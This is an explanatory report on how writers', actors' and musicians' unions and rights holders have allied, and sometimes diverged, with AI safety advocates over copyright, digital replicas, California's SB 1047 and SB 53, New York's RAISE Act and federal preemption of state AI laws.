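# Creative industries and rights holders as allies of AI safety advocates

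## Who the parties are and what each wants

Writers, artists, musicians, actors and the companies that own their work have been organising over artificial intelligence since about 2023, when programs that produce text, images and music on request came into wide use. They object that AI companies copy their work to build these programs without asking or paying, and that the programs then compete with them and can imitate a living person's voice or face. AI safety advocates work mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, by which they mean mass casualties, an irreversible loss of human control, or human extinction. They are a fairly small community of researchers, nonprofits and policy campaigners, and some of them have looked to the creative industries for the members, famous names and lobbying experience they lack. Between 2024 and 2026, people from both groups signed some of the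 same letters and backed some of the same bills, but at other times the groups wanted different things from the same companies.

"The creative industries" is a loose name for parties that often bargain against each other. Creators make or perform creative work, and include authors, illustrators, musicians and actors. Rights holders own the copyright or related rights in that work, and are often publishers, record labels or studios.

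### Creators, unions, owners and coalitions

Novelists, illustrators and songwriters who work for themselves often own their copyrights, at least until they sign them over. Individual creators mostly act through open letters and associations such as the Authors Guild, because one author has almost no bargaining power against a technology company, while a few thousand, some of them famous, have rather more.

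Film and television workers rarely own what they make, and they act through unions. SAG-AFTRA represents actors and other performers, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, the Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors and their teams, and IATSE represents stage and film crews. The unions work to protect wages, health insurance and jobs, and they treat AI as part of that work. IATSE's *Core Principles for Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2023) begins with the threat to members' livelihoods. Crews fear that studios will use AI to replace them rather than give it to them as a tool, according to a Duke University review of AI in film production.

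SAG-AFTRA, the WGA and the DGA each signed a four-year contract with the studios in 2026. The law firm Jackson Lewis compared the actors' and writers' contracts and found that the actors concentrated on likeness, voice and synthetic performances, and the writers on how studios use scripts. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* gives the actors' terms. Producers state that they do not intend to put a "synthetic performer", a figure made entirely by generative AI that copies no particular actor, in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value". They may not use a digital replica (an AI-generated imitation of a real person's voice or appearance) to replace a striking actor, and they need an "articulable business reason" to scan anyone. SAG-AFTRA members approved the deal with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported.

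The writers won only limited rights over AI training. According to the WGA's contract summary, a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any pay for writers. Studios must give the directors similar notice, the Miami Herald reported, and directors gained control over any AI-generated footage in their projects, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. When the DGA (2026) announced the agreement, its president, the film-maker Christopher Nolan, named three priorities: the health plan, jobs, and members' security as AI changes the industry.

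Unsurprisingly, none of these published terms concerns catastrophic risk. Most film studios are not frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), so they have little to concede on the subject. A union that wants to address catastrophic risk has to do so through politics, spending its members' money on a matter outside their contract.

Labels, studios and publishers own copyrights, so they sue AI companies for copying their work or sell them permission to use it. They are also employers and producers, and they use AI to cut production costs. A studio can consistently want strict copyright protection against AI companies and few limits on how it uses AI with its own staff. In November 2026 Nolan said that the directors were focused on "holding the studios to account for protecting their copyrights". The Trichordist's *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human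 Paid* discusses this remark at length. Directors generally do not own their films, but their residuals (payments for reuse) depend on what the owners do with those films.

In music, the same quarrel has gone to court. In 2024 Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group sued Suno and Udio, whose products generate songs, for mass infringement. In late 2025 both labels settled with Udio, Warner also settled with Suno, and they licensed their catalogues for new models. On June 5, 2026 the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the instrumentalists' union, sued the two labels over money that had already changed hands. Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians’ union sues UMG and Warner Music* (2026) reports the union's claim that its contract requires payment when a label puts a recording to a "new use", that AI training is such a use, and that the session players have received neither money nor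 a list of the recordings involved. Universal replied that it makes licensing agreements so that artists get paid, and both labels complained that the suit came during contract talks. The union later changed the defendants after Warner objected that its parent company was the wrong one, as Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* reported.

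Other performers have similar complaints. Artists and songwriters have received letters informing them that their work is already included in an AI licence, according to a coalition statement in The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements*. The consultancy WPI Economics counted 274 commercial deals between AI developers and creative industries as of 2026, according to the same article.

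Umbrella campaigns bring all these groups together in public. The largest in the United States is the Human Artistry Campaign, which began at the South by Southwest festival in March 2023 and had more than 70 members within two weeks. IMPALA's *Human Artistry Campaign Adds 25+ New Members* (2023) lists an unusual mix: SAG-AFTRA, the AFM and the Authors Guild alongside the Recording Industry Association of America and the Association of American Publishers, as well as the players' unions of American football, baseball and ice hockey, whose members have faces and voices to protect. The WGA, the DGA and IATSE were not listed, though the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, was. By early 2026 the campaign had over 180 member organisations.

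Its founding text, which the New York musicians' union magazine reprinted as Allegro's *Human Artistry Campaign celebrates creativity* (2025), consists of seven principles:

1. Technology has long helped human expression, and AI will too.
2. Works by humans will keep an essential place in people's lives.
3. Anyone who uses copyrighted works, or professional performers' voices and likenesses, needs permission and a licence on free-market terms.
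4. Governments should create no new copyright exemptions for AI developers.
5. Copyright should cover only what humans create, and not the output of machines alone.
6. Developers should keep complete records of the works they train on, and should label purely AI-made content.
7. Creators should have a seat at the table when governments make AI policy.

The text calls developments in AI "exciting" and welcomes AI as a studio tool, so the movement does not oppose the technology itself. A label and a session guitarist can both sign the text because its third principle requires a licence from "all rightsholders" but doesn't specify who within the industry gets the money.

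### How a model learns from copied works

The dispute over training data, the text, images, sound and video from which a model learns, makes more sense once the mechanics are clear. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes them, using language models as its example:

1. The developer collects works in very large numbers, much of it from the internet. Collecting a work means making a copy of it.
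2. The developer filters the collection, since scraped text is full of error messages and pictures often carry wrong labels.
3. Software converts the text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks.
4. The model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, starts with random weights and predicts each next token in a passage. Software compares the prediction with the token that the author really wrote and shifts the weights slightly to make that token likelier. With a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, for instance, training raises the probability of "people" after "There are few".
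5. The process repeats over the whole collection until the model has picked up patterns that carry over to text it has never met.

Image models learn in much the same way from captioned pictures, or by removing random noise from pictures.

The Office cites a 2022 Google experiment that used more than 2 billion documents, including 4 million books that made up about a fifth of the data by size. Rightsify, a music licensing company, told the Office that a rudimentary music model needs perhaps 1,000 songs and a commercially viable one at least a million. Developers cite such figures to argue that nobody could negotiate licences for everything. But how much data a model needs is an open question. Cornell researchers trained an image model on about 70 million Creative Commons pictures, less than 3% of the amount used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, and reported comparable performance.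 If results like this hold for the strongest models, each rights holder has less bargaining power, because a developer can do without their work.

Withdrawing a work after training is much harder than withholding it beforehand. Training on each work adjusts the same set of weights, so a work can't be deleted from the finished model like a file from a folder. The Trichordist compares the problem to taking the eggs out of a baked cake, and says that no widely accepted method can guarantee complete removal of a recording from today's largest music models. A right to opt out is therefore most useful before training starts.

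### What the law lets each party control

Copyright lets the owner of a work control copying of it. It covers the particular words, notes or images, but not a general style or the sound of someone's voice. Because training involves copying, AI companies in the United States rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use (including whether it is "transformative", meaning it adds something new with a different purpose), the nature of the original, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

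The Copyright Office sided fully with neither rights holders nor AI developers. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Generative AI Training May Not Qualify for the Fair Use Defense* (2025) reports its conclusion that companies presumptively infringe when they copy works into training data. But the Office also said that training on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative", a passage that IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use Amid Major* (2025) led with. That finding helps developers on only one of the four fair use factors. President Trump fired the Librarian of Congress the day before the report came out and the head of the Copyright Office the day after. The Office only advises, and the courts will decide the question. Lawsuits over training have already produced one settlement of $1.5 billion.

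In a licensing deal, a rights holder permits an AI company to use works in return for money, equity or other benefits. The rights holder decides whether to sign, so if a label owns a recording, the guitarist who played on it has whatever say their contract provides.

Likeness rights belong to the person. In the United States they are known as the "right of publicity", rest mainly on state law, and govern commercial use of a name, voice or image. The Trichordist's main argument is that a label can own a recording of a guitarist without owning the guitarist's identity, so a licence for one does not cover the other. It is unsettled whether a user violates any of Christopher Nolan's rights by using his name to ask for a scene that looks like one of his films.

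All of this law concerns what goes into a model or whom its output imitates, not what the model can do. A developer could pay for every sentence in its training data and still produce a system that helps someone build a weapon or that evades its operators' control. A model trained on pirated novels, meanwhile, might be too weak to endanger anyone. Safety advocates who hope for an alliance with rights holders therefore start with a mismatch between what this law covers and the dangers they want to prevent.

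### What creators have asked for

The best-known demand is a one-sentence statement published in October 2024 by Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer. It calls the unlicensed use of creative works for AI training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works". According to The Art Newspaper (2024), Newton-Rex had co-founded Jukedeck, an AI music company that TikTok's owner bought in 2019. He had also resigned from an executive post at Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, because the company treated training on copyrighted work as fair use. Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI* reported over 25,000 early signatures, including those of Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA and the actor Kevin Bacon. The novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and all five members of Radiohead also signed. The total later reached nearly 50,000, according to Publishers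 Weekly's *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer*.

Newton-Rex has also cited a poll in which 74% of respondents thought AI companies should pay rights holders for training data. The pollster was the AI Policy Institute, a think tank better known for surveys on the dangers of advanced AI, so the two camps were at least reading each other's material. The statement itself, though, is only against unlicensed use, so a signatory could accept any model, however powerful, once its developer had paid.

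In January 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign made the preference for licences explicit by launching "Stealing Isn't Innovation", a series of newspaper advertisements and social-media banners. Several hundred creators backed it at first, and more than 1,000 had done so by March. In its declaration, the campaign pointed out that some technology firms already license their training content and called on the rest to do the same, according to Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026). In the launch text, carried in Allegro's *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026), it asked for licensing, a healthy enforcement environment and a right to opt out of training.

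Some of the campaign's arguments conflict with the safety agenda. It says unlicensed copying destroys jobs and fills the internet with deepfakes and "AI slop". It also says the practice deprives future models of good human material, which could lead to "model collapse", the decline that can occur when models train on other models' output. The campaign concludes that respect for copyright will help America "retain its AI superiority". That claim is presumably meant to persuade Washington, but a safety advocate who wants frontier developers to slow down would be unlikely to offer them better data as an inducement.

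Critics doubt that licensing would help most creators. In *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*, Hogg and Garcia (2026), of the policy groups Foundation for American Innovation and Public Knowledge, argued that independent artists were unlikely to benefit and that the gains would go to companies with the resources to negotiate. The Copyright Alliance, a lobby for rights holders and creators, replied in IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign* (2026) that without a right to refuse, the same artists would have nothing to offer in a negotiation. Both points seem right. A right to refuse is worth something only to whoever holds it, and the AFM, a musicians' union, claims in its lawsuit that two very large rights holders kept the proceeds. The Alliance also said that creators and creative companies "have never been more united", which looks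 less credible now because the musicians sued three months later.

### What safety advocates ask for

Safety advocates direct most of their proposals at the handful of frontier developers. They want each developer to publish a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They also want outsiders to test models, because a company has reasons to be lenient when it evaluates its own work. They ask for a duty to report serious incidents to a public authority, and for legal protection for whistleblowers, because employees often learn of a danger long before any regulator does. Many also want developers to be liable for disasters their models cause.

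AI safety advocates disagree about how far to restrict AI development. Some think rules could make continued development acceptably safe. Others want to halt work on superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until somebody can show how to control it. Neither position depends much on who owns the training data.

| Demand | Creators and rights holders | Safety advocates | Overlap |
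|---|---|---|---|
| Permission and pay for training | Central | Rarely take a position | Little |
| Control over digital replicas | Central for performers | A side issue, mostly about fraud and deception | Some |
| Training-data disclosure | Wanted, to detect copying | Useful, to learn what shaped a model | Partial |
| Safety frameworks, outside testing, incident reports | Absent from the main campaigns | Central | Little |
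| Whistleblower protection | Could expose secret copying | Central | Possible |
| Liability | For infringement and imitation | For catastrophic harm | Same tool, different harm |
| Freedom of states to pass AI laws | Wanted where state law protects voice and likeness | Wanted where states pass safety laws | Substantial, while both need it |
| Halt to superintelligence | Some individuals | Some organisations | Partial |

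Rights holders and safety advocates seem most likely to agree on training-data disclosure, a requirement that developers say which works or kinds of works they used. Several bills have proposed it. Even then, the two sides need different details. An author wants to know whether a particular book was used, while a safety researcher would rather know whether the data included virology papers.

### What would count as a durable partner

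Coalitions of convenience are common and legitimate in politics, but the risk for safety advocates is that opponents can easily break one up. A developer can pay the rights holders, or a legislator can write a carve-out, an exemption that protects one group's concern, often to end that group's opposition to a bill. A durable partner is a group that keeps backing safety measures after it has won its own demands or accepted a payment or carve-out.

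1. *Did the group support a safety measure that gave its members nothing?* Support for a bill that also protects voices or reveals training data proves little about a group's interest in catastrophic risk. Support for a bill about testing frontier models proves more.
2. *Did it stay when offered a carve-out?* A group that takes the exemption and drops its opposition has shown what it came for. Where nobody made an offer, the question has no answer, and a group's continued presence should not count as loyalty.
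3. *Did it stay after it was paid or legislated for?* This is the hardest test and the rarest, because most creators' demands remain unmet. It also needs some care about who received the money: a label's settlement says nothing about whether its musicians feel satisfied.

For each question, it also matters whether an individual or an organization acted. An actor who signs a letter commits little beyond their name, but a union that endorses a bill commits lobbyists and goodwill with legislators, and its leaders may have to justify the expense to members who joined for other reasons, such as health insurance.

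## Hollywood's support for California's SB 1047

In September 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, followed by more than 125 film, television and music figures, asked the governor of California to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill that had no provisions on copyright, voices or faces. It was the first large campaign in which people from the creative industries and AI safety advocates wanted the same law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Three outside groups sponsored and promoted it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

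### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models. Wiener stressed that it reached companies spending more than $100 million to train a model, or $10 million to fine-tune one (that is, to train an existing model further on new data), Fortune (2024) reported. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis from June of that year, gives the duties in detail:

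1. Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety plan. The plan had to name the tests that would show whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and the conditions under which the developer would shut it down.
2. The developer also needed the means to carry out a full shutdown, stopping the training, the model and every copy under its own control. Copies that other people had downloaded did not count.
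3. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and add reasonable safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.
4. After a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, the developer had 72 hours to tell the state.
5. The developer could not stop employees from reporting violations to the state's attorney general, or punish them for it.

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The June draft let the attorney general seek penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

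Wiener softened the bill over the summer, partly to meet requests from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The bill kept its provisions on safety plans, shutdown, liability and whistleblower protection. But none of these would have given actors new rights over their voices or faces, or required companies to tell novelists whose books they had copied.

### The performers' own bills

SAG-AFTRA's priorities in Sacramento that year were two other bills. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas*, the union helped draft AB 2602. That bill stops an employer from using a digital replica if the replica replaces work the performer could have done in person, the contract does not specify how the employer will use it, and the performer had no lawyer or union when making the deal. Variety noted that performers'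 contracts often claim likeness rights "throughout the universe" and in media not yet invented, and an employer could read such language as permission to build a replica. For 70 years after a performer's death, AB 1836 lets the performer's estate decide whether anyone may make a replica.

The studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association, at first opposed these two bills, then moved to neutral after legislators amended them to protect ordinary post-production techniques and free speech, Variety reported. The studios seem to have stayed out of the debate over SB 1047. Neither the association nor any studio appears among the supporters or opponents that committee staff listed in June 2024, when most of the opposition came from technology and general business groups. Producers such as J.J. Abrams and Shonda Rhimes later signed the open letter, but as individuals.

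No creative union was on the June list either. The creative sector got involved only after the legislature had passed the bill and Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign it.

| 2024 | AB 2602 and AB 1836 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | Legislature passes both | Legislature passes it |
| By September 11 | Both await Newsom's decision | SAG-AFTRA writes to Newsom in support |
| September 16 | Newsom signs both at the union's headquarters | Still awaits his decision |
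| September 24 | Both signed | Entertainment figures publish their open letter |
| September 29 | Both signed | Newsom vetoes it |

Jodi Long, who led SAG-AFTRA's Los Angeles local, gave the date Newsom signed the performers' two bills in *A Message From Los Angeles Local President Jodi Long*. The date helps distinguish the union's endorsement of SB 1047 from the celebrities' letter, since the two are sometimes easy to confuse. The union wrote while both bills were still on Newsom's desk, and the celebrities wrote after he had signed them.

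### What the union and the celebrities wrote

SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, accurately told Newsom in a letter that the bill would require developers to test for and guard against disasters such as AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure or the development of biological weapons, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024). The union wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", citing deepfake pornography of its members and the theft of their likenesses, and called SB 1047 "a measured first step". It was reasoning from harms its members had suffered to disasters it had heard about from others. This leaves a gap in its argument, because a developer could have fully complied with SB 1047 while its customers went on making deepfakes of actors.

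The open letter of September 24 made a clearer case. Its signatories included Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal, Mark Hamill, Ava DuVernay and the songwriter Diane Warren, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). They thanked Newsom for the two replica bills and told him that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". As evidence, they cited a letter in which more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies warned of biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also reminded him that most of them lived in California and had voted for him.

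SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, and 12 members of its national board also signed. Their signatures tie the letter more closely to the union than those of film stars alone would. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* found that the union's legislation tracker listed 18 other AI bills, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. SB 1047 was the first AI bill outside its own industry that the union had backed.

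### How the two groups came into contact

There is little public information about Hollywood's support for SB 1047. An unnamed person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories had written the open letter, which The Verge took as a sign of real enthusiasm. At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had already posted on social media in support of the bill.

About two weeks before Newsom's deadline, the bill's sponsors were recruiting "creators and influencers" through a web page, *Help spread the word!*, which asked for short videos and offered talking points, a draft script and comments on the result. By the day of the veto, they had a working relationship with several actors. In a press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three sponsors offered journalists interviews with Mark Ruffalo, Sean Astin and three other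 SAG-AFTRA leaders through a contact at the Center for AI Safety. They also counted more than 180 artists among the bill's supporters by then. After the veto, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with safety advocates. It gave readers messages by Ruffalo and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt to share, alongside one by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

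None of this explains how SAG-AFTRA itself came to write its letter. The recruiting page linked to news of the letter, so at least that version of the page came later. The union may have been drawn in through organised labour. The service workers' union SEIU had backed SB 1047 since at least June, and the state's labour federation also joined the campaign. SAG-AFTRA and the state federation both belong to the AFL-CIO, and unions often support each other's bills. This is a guess, but it would explain the timing without anyone from an AI safety group having persuaded the actors.

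### The veto

Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". But at a technology conference the same week, he said he worried about a chilling effect on the industry and distinguished "demonstrable" risks, such as replicas of actors, from "hypothetical" ones.

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size. He argued that small specialised models could turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill would put strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and mentioned "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and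 for going too far.

Even before the veto, according to The Verge's unnamed contact, a few of the celebrities felt that Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare, so that the public would think he had dealt with AI when he meant to veto the bigger bill. Others still trusted him. There is no sign that he offered performers their bills in exchange for silence on SB 1047, and the signing did not quiet them. He may have found it easier to veto a safety bill after doing something popular about AI. That would be awkward for safety advocates, because their allies' victory would have contributed to their own defeat.

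### Why they supported it

The signatories were grateful to Newsom, which explains the open letter's polite tone but does little to explain why they signed it. Gratitude would more naturally have led them not to press him on a bill he seemed inclined to veto. Gratitude to the safety groups would make more sense as a motive, but those groups do not appear to have played any notable part in passing the replica bills.

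A general dislike of big technology companies also explains much of the support. The open letter ended with the hope that Newsom would stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". The director Adam McKay urged him not to "cave to Big Tech". The comedian Adam Conover said in a video that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but he supported the bill because he thought the billionaires who run the industry were creating real risks. The same dislike drew supporters from outside Hollywood. The president of the National Organization for Women, which wrote to Newsom at the same time as SAG-AFTRA, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold these companies to account. Someone with this motive doesn't need a view on whether AI could escape human control, and might support a copyright bill or an antitrust case just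 as readily as a safety bill.

Signing carried little risk for most of the signatories, since actors have little to lose by opposing technology companies. A few had more at stake because they were asking a favour of a politician they knew. Abrams had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign, and several others had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. SAG-AFTRA took a somewhat larger risk by writing before Newsom had signed its own bills, but he had worked with the union on them and was unlikely to punish it for one letter.

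The evidence that supporters acted on principle comes from a smaller group who did more than sign. Astin sent Newsom a detailed letter of his own, arguing that only SB 1047 dealt with the largest language models and the computer clusters behind them. The Verge's contact said many of the celebrities had read the whole bill and had opinions on particular sections. After the veto, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt wrote in *Governor Newsom’s Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, published in TIME, that AI was threatening actors' livelihoods but that other risks were "even more alarming". They quoted AI scientists' warnings about extinction. They also told readers to "follow the money", so they believed in the danger and were also angry at the industry.

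Most of the people on the long list probably signed out of hostility to the companies, and perhaps a dozen, some of them senior in the union, out of real concern about catastrophe. The difference in motive hardly mattered to a campaign with two weeks to run, but it matters more for what happened next, because Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt promised that "we will fight in greater numbers" when a similar bill came up.

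### Who came back for SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it on September 29, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The new bill was much weaker and was based on a report by experts Newsom had appointed. It requires the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Employees who work on safety risks get whistleblower protection. The state does not prescribe any safety standard, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Like SB 1047, the bill included no provisions specifically for creators.

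No creative union, including SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild, appears among the supporters listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) or the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), both from September. Neither document lists a studio or record label on either side. Of the five labour bodies that SB 1047's sponsors had named in their coalition, SEIU, the Iron Workers and the state labour federation backed SB 53, while SAG-AFTRA and the food workers' union UFCW did not.

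These lists record positions that organisations had registered with the legislature. In 2024, SAG-AFTRA wrote to the governor only after the legislature had finished. The lists would not include a similarly late letter on SB 53 or a film star's video, so they cannot be used to check whether Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt kept their promise. StateScoop reported one late appeal to Newsom to sign SB 53, but the groups it named campaign on technology and privacy, not on behalf of performers.

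Like the creators, the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation were prominent in 2024 but are missing from the 2025 lists. SB 53 probably needed these allies less, because Anthropic supported it and Newsom could hardly dismiss recommendations from experts he had chosen himself. Big majorities in the legislature had not saved SB 1047 from his veto, so his attitude mattered most, and by September 2025 advocates had much less reason to use famous people to persuade him.

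The other likely reason is that performers had more urgent concerns. KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento* reported that SAG-AFTRA was backing AB 412, a bill on disclosing copyrighted training material. Danny Lin, president of the Animation Guild, testified at a hearing on AI and copyright about an industry "bleeding out" in Los Angeles, according to Politico Pro's *Hollywood’s AI copyright frustrations boil over*. A union whose members are losing work has to limit what it asks of legislators. SAG-AFTRA could back SB 1047 alongside its own bills in 2024, but catastrophic risk did not become one of its regular causes.

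### New York's RAISE Act

Events in New York followed a similar order but ended differently. On August 14, 2025, the union sent Governor Kathy Hochul two letters. In SAG-AFTRA's *Support S.8420-A (Gianaris)* (2025), it asked for a law requiring advertisers to disclose their use of synthetic performers. In SAG-AFTRA's *Support S.8391 (Gianaris)* (2025), it asked for a law requiring consent before anyone uses a digital replica of a dead performer in a film or similar work. Hochul signed both bills on December 11 at the union's New York office, much as Newsom had done in Los Angeles.

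Hochul was also considering the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to the California safety bills. The version the legislature passed had shorter deadlines and far higher penalties than SB 53. It set a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for a repeat. Hochul responded with a text copied almost word for word from SB 53, City & State (2025) reported, and legislators secured a few changes to strengthen it. She signed the act on December 19, eight days after signing the performers' bills.

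Whether SAG-AFTRA took a position on RAISE is unclear; its two August letters supported its own bills. At least one arts organisation, Dance/NYC, which serves the city's dancers and dance companies, supported the act. Its *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) asked readers in November to press Hochul to sign, and presented the act as a way to "build towards a future of AI protections for cultural and other workers". RAISE deals with severe risks from the largest developers' models, not dancers' jobs, so Dance/NYC backed it partly in the hope of a different law later.

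## Creators and the fight over state AI laws, 2025–2026

Performers and safety advocates won their laws in the California and New York legislatures, but Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which is called preemption. Technology leaders have lobbied for preemption, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Creators and safety advocates both stood to lose from preemption, which gave them a better reason to work together than they had over SB 1047. In 2025, almost all the creative groups that spoke up opposed it. In 2026, when the White House offered a package that combined preemption with a federal law on voices and faces, most of the largest creative groups either welcomed the package or kept quiet.

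### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. One provision would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years and from enforcing many of their existing AI laws. IATSE, the stage and film crews' union, had opposed the idea earlier that month in *Three US Policy Developments Regarding Artificial Intelligence for Behind-the-Scenes Entertainment Workers*.

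The day after the House vote, 33 organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate. The Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) warned that the provision would endanger state laws against deepfakes. It also defended state laws that make companies disclose their training material, because without disclosure a creator can hardly prove that a company copied anything. The signatories included SAG-AFTRA, IATSE, the American Federation of Musicians, the Recording Academy (which runs the Grammy awards) and two associations of independent record labels. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the major labels, belongs to the campaign but did not sign.

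The letter mentioned public safety in general terms but not catastrophic risk. SB 53 was still a bill, and no state had a law on frontier models yet. Safety advocates were therefore defending states' power to pass such laws, while creators had laws already passed to protect.

In June SAG-AFTRA and IATSE also signed an AFL-CIO letter to the Senate (2025). Meanwhile the Senate Commerce Committee had rewritten the provision out of concern that it broke the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget matters out of budget bills. The new text required states to comply with the moratorium if they wanted money from a federal broadband programme, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

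### The exemption for Tennessee

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law, protects artists' voices from AI imitation. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium on state AI laws would undo it, along with laws against child sexual abuse material. On June 30 she announced a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican steering the moratorium through the Senate. It cut the term to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

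The privacy group EPIC (2025) pointed out the same day that this condition could cancel the exemption. A general law against fraud burdens an AI company no more than any other business. But Tennessee wrote the ELVIS Act in response to AI voice cloning, so most of its burden falls by design on people who make or use AI. A court could easily call that disproportionate, and then the exemption would not cover the law Blackburn had negotiated it to protect.

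Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode AI, two advocacy groups that work on AI safety, opposed the compromise on similar grounds. Many children's organisations and a few musicians' groups, including the Music Artists Coalition and the Society of Composers & Lyricists, did the same.

Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day, saying its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the whole provision, which the Senate did on July 1 by a vote of 99–1. Cruz complained that the agreement had "protected the rights of creative artists" and that "outside interests" had opposed it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*. The Human Artistry Campaign and the RIAA (2025) thanked Blackburn and Cantwell, and the RIAA's chief executive, Mitch Glazier,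 credited them with protecting "artists and rightsholders".

Cruz said the moratorium could have passed easily with Blackburn's support, even though the Senate voted 99–1 against it. If he is right, the outcome depended heavily on one senator. Blackburn represented a state with a large music industry, and a law protecting singers was one of her two main concerns. Creators were not solely responsible for the result, since Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders had rallied other Republican governors against the moratorium and child-safety groups had campaigned hard against it. Safety advocates got the result they wanted largely because of laws that had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

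### Opposition on a condition

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. On November 20 the AFL-CIO (2025) urged House members to keep preemption out of the bill.

The Directors Guild of America, which had not signed the Human Artistry Campaign's letter in May, later condemned the "extractive, profit-at-all-costs lawlessness of the dominant AI developers" in its *DGA Statement on Proposed Federal Moratorium of State-Level AI Regulations* (2025). It listed the harms that states were trying to prevent, from child exploitation to intellectual property theft. It also said Washington should not repeat "the mistakes of the 1990s", when in its view legislators gave up online accountability for the sake of innovation.

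Congressional leaders left preemption of state AI laws out of the defence bill. Eleven unions, including SAG-AFTRA, the DGA, IATSE and the Writers Guild of America East, welcomed the decision in the Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO's *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (2025). They objected to stopping states from enforcing "AI safety laws", but the laws they described dealt with deepfakes, transparency and discrimination.

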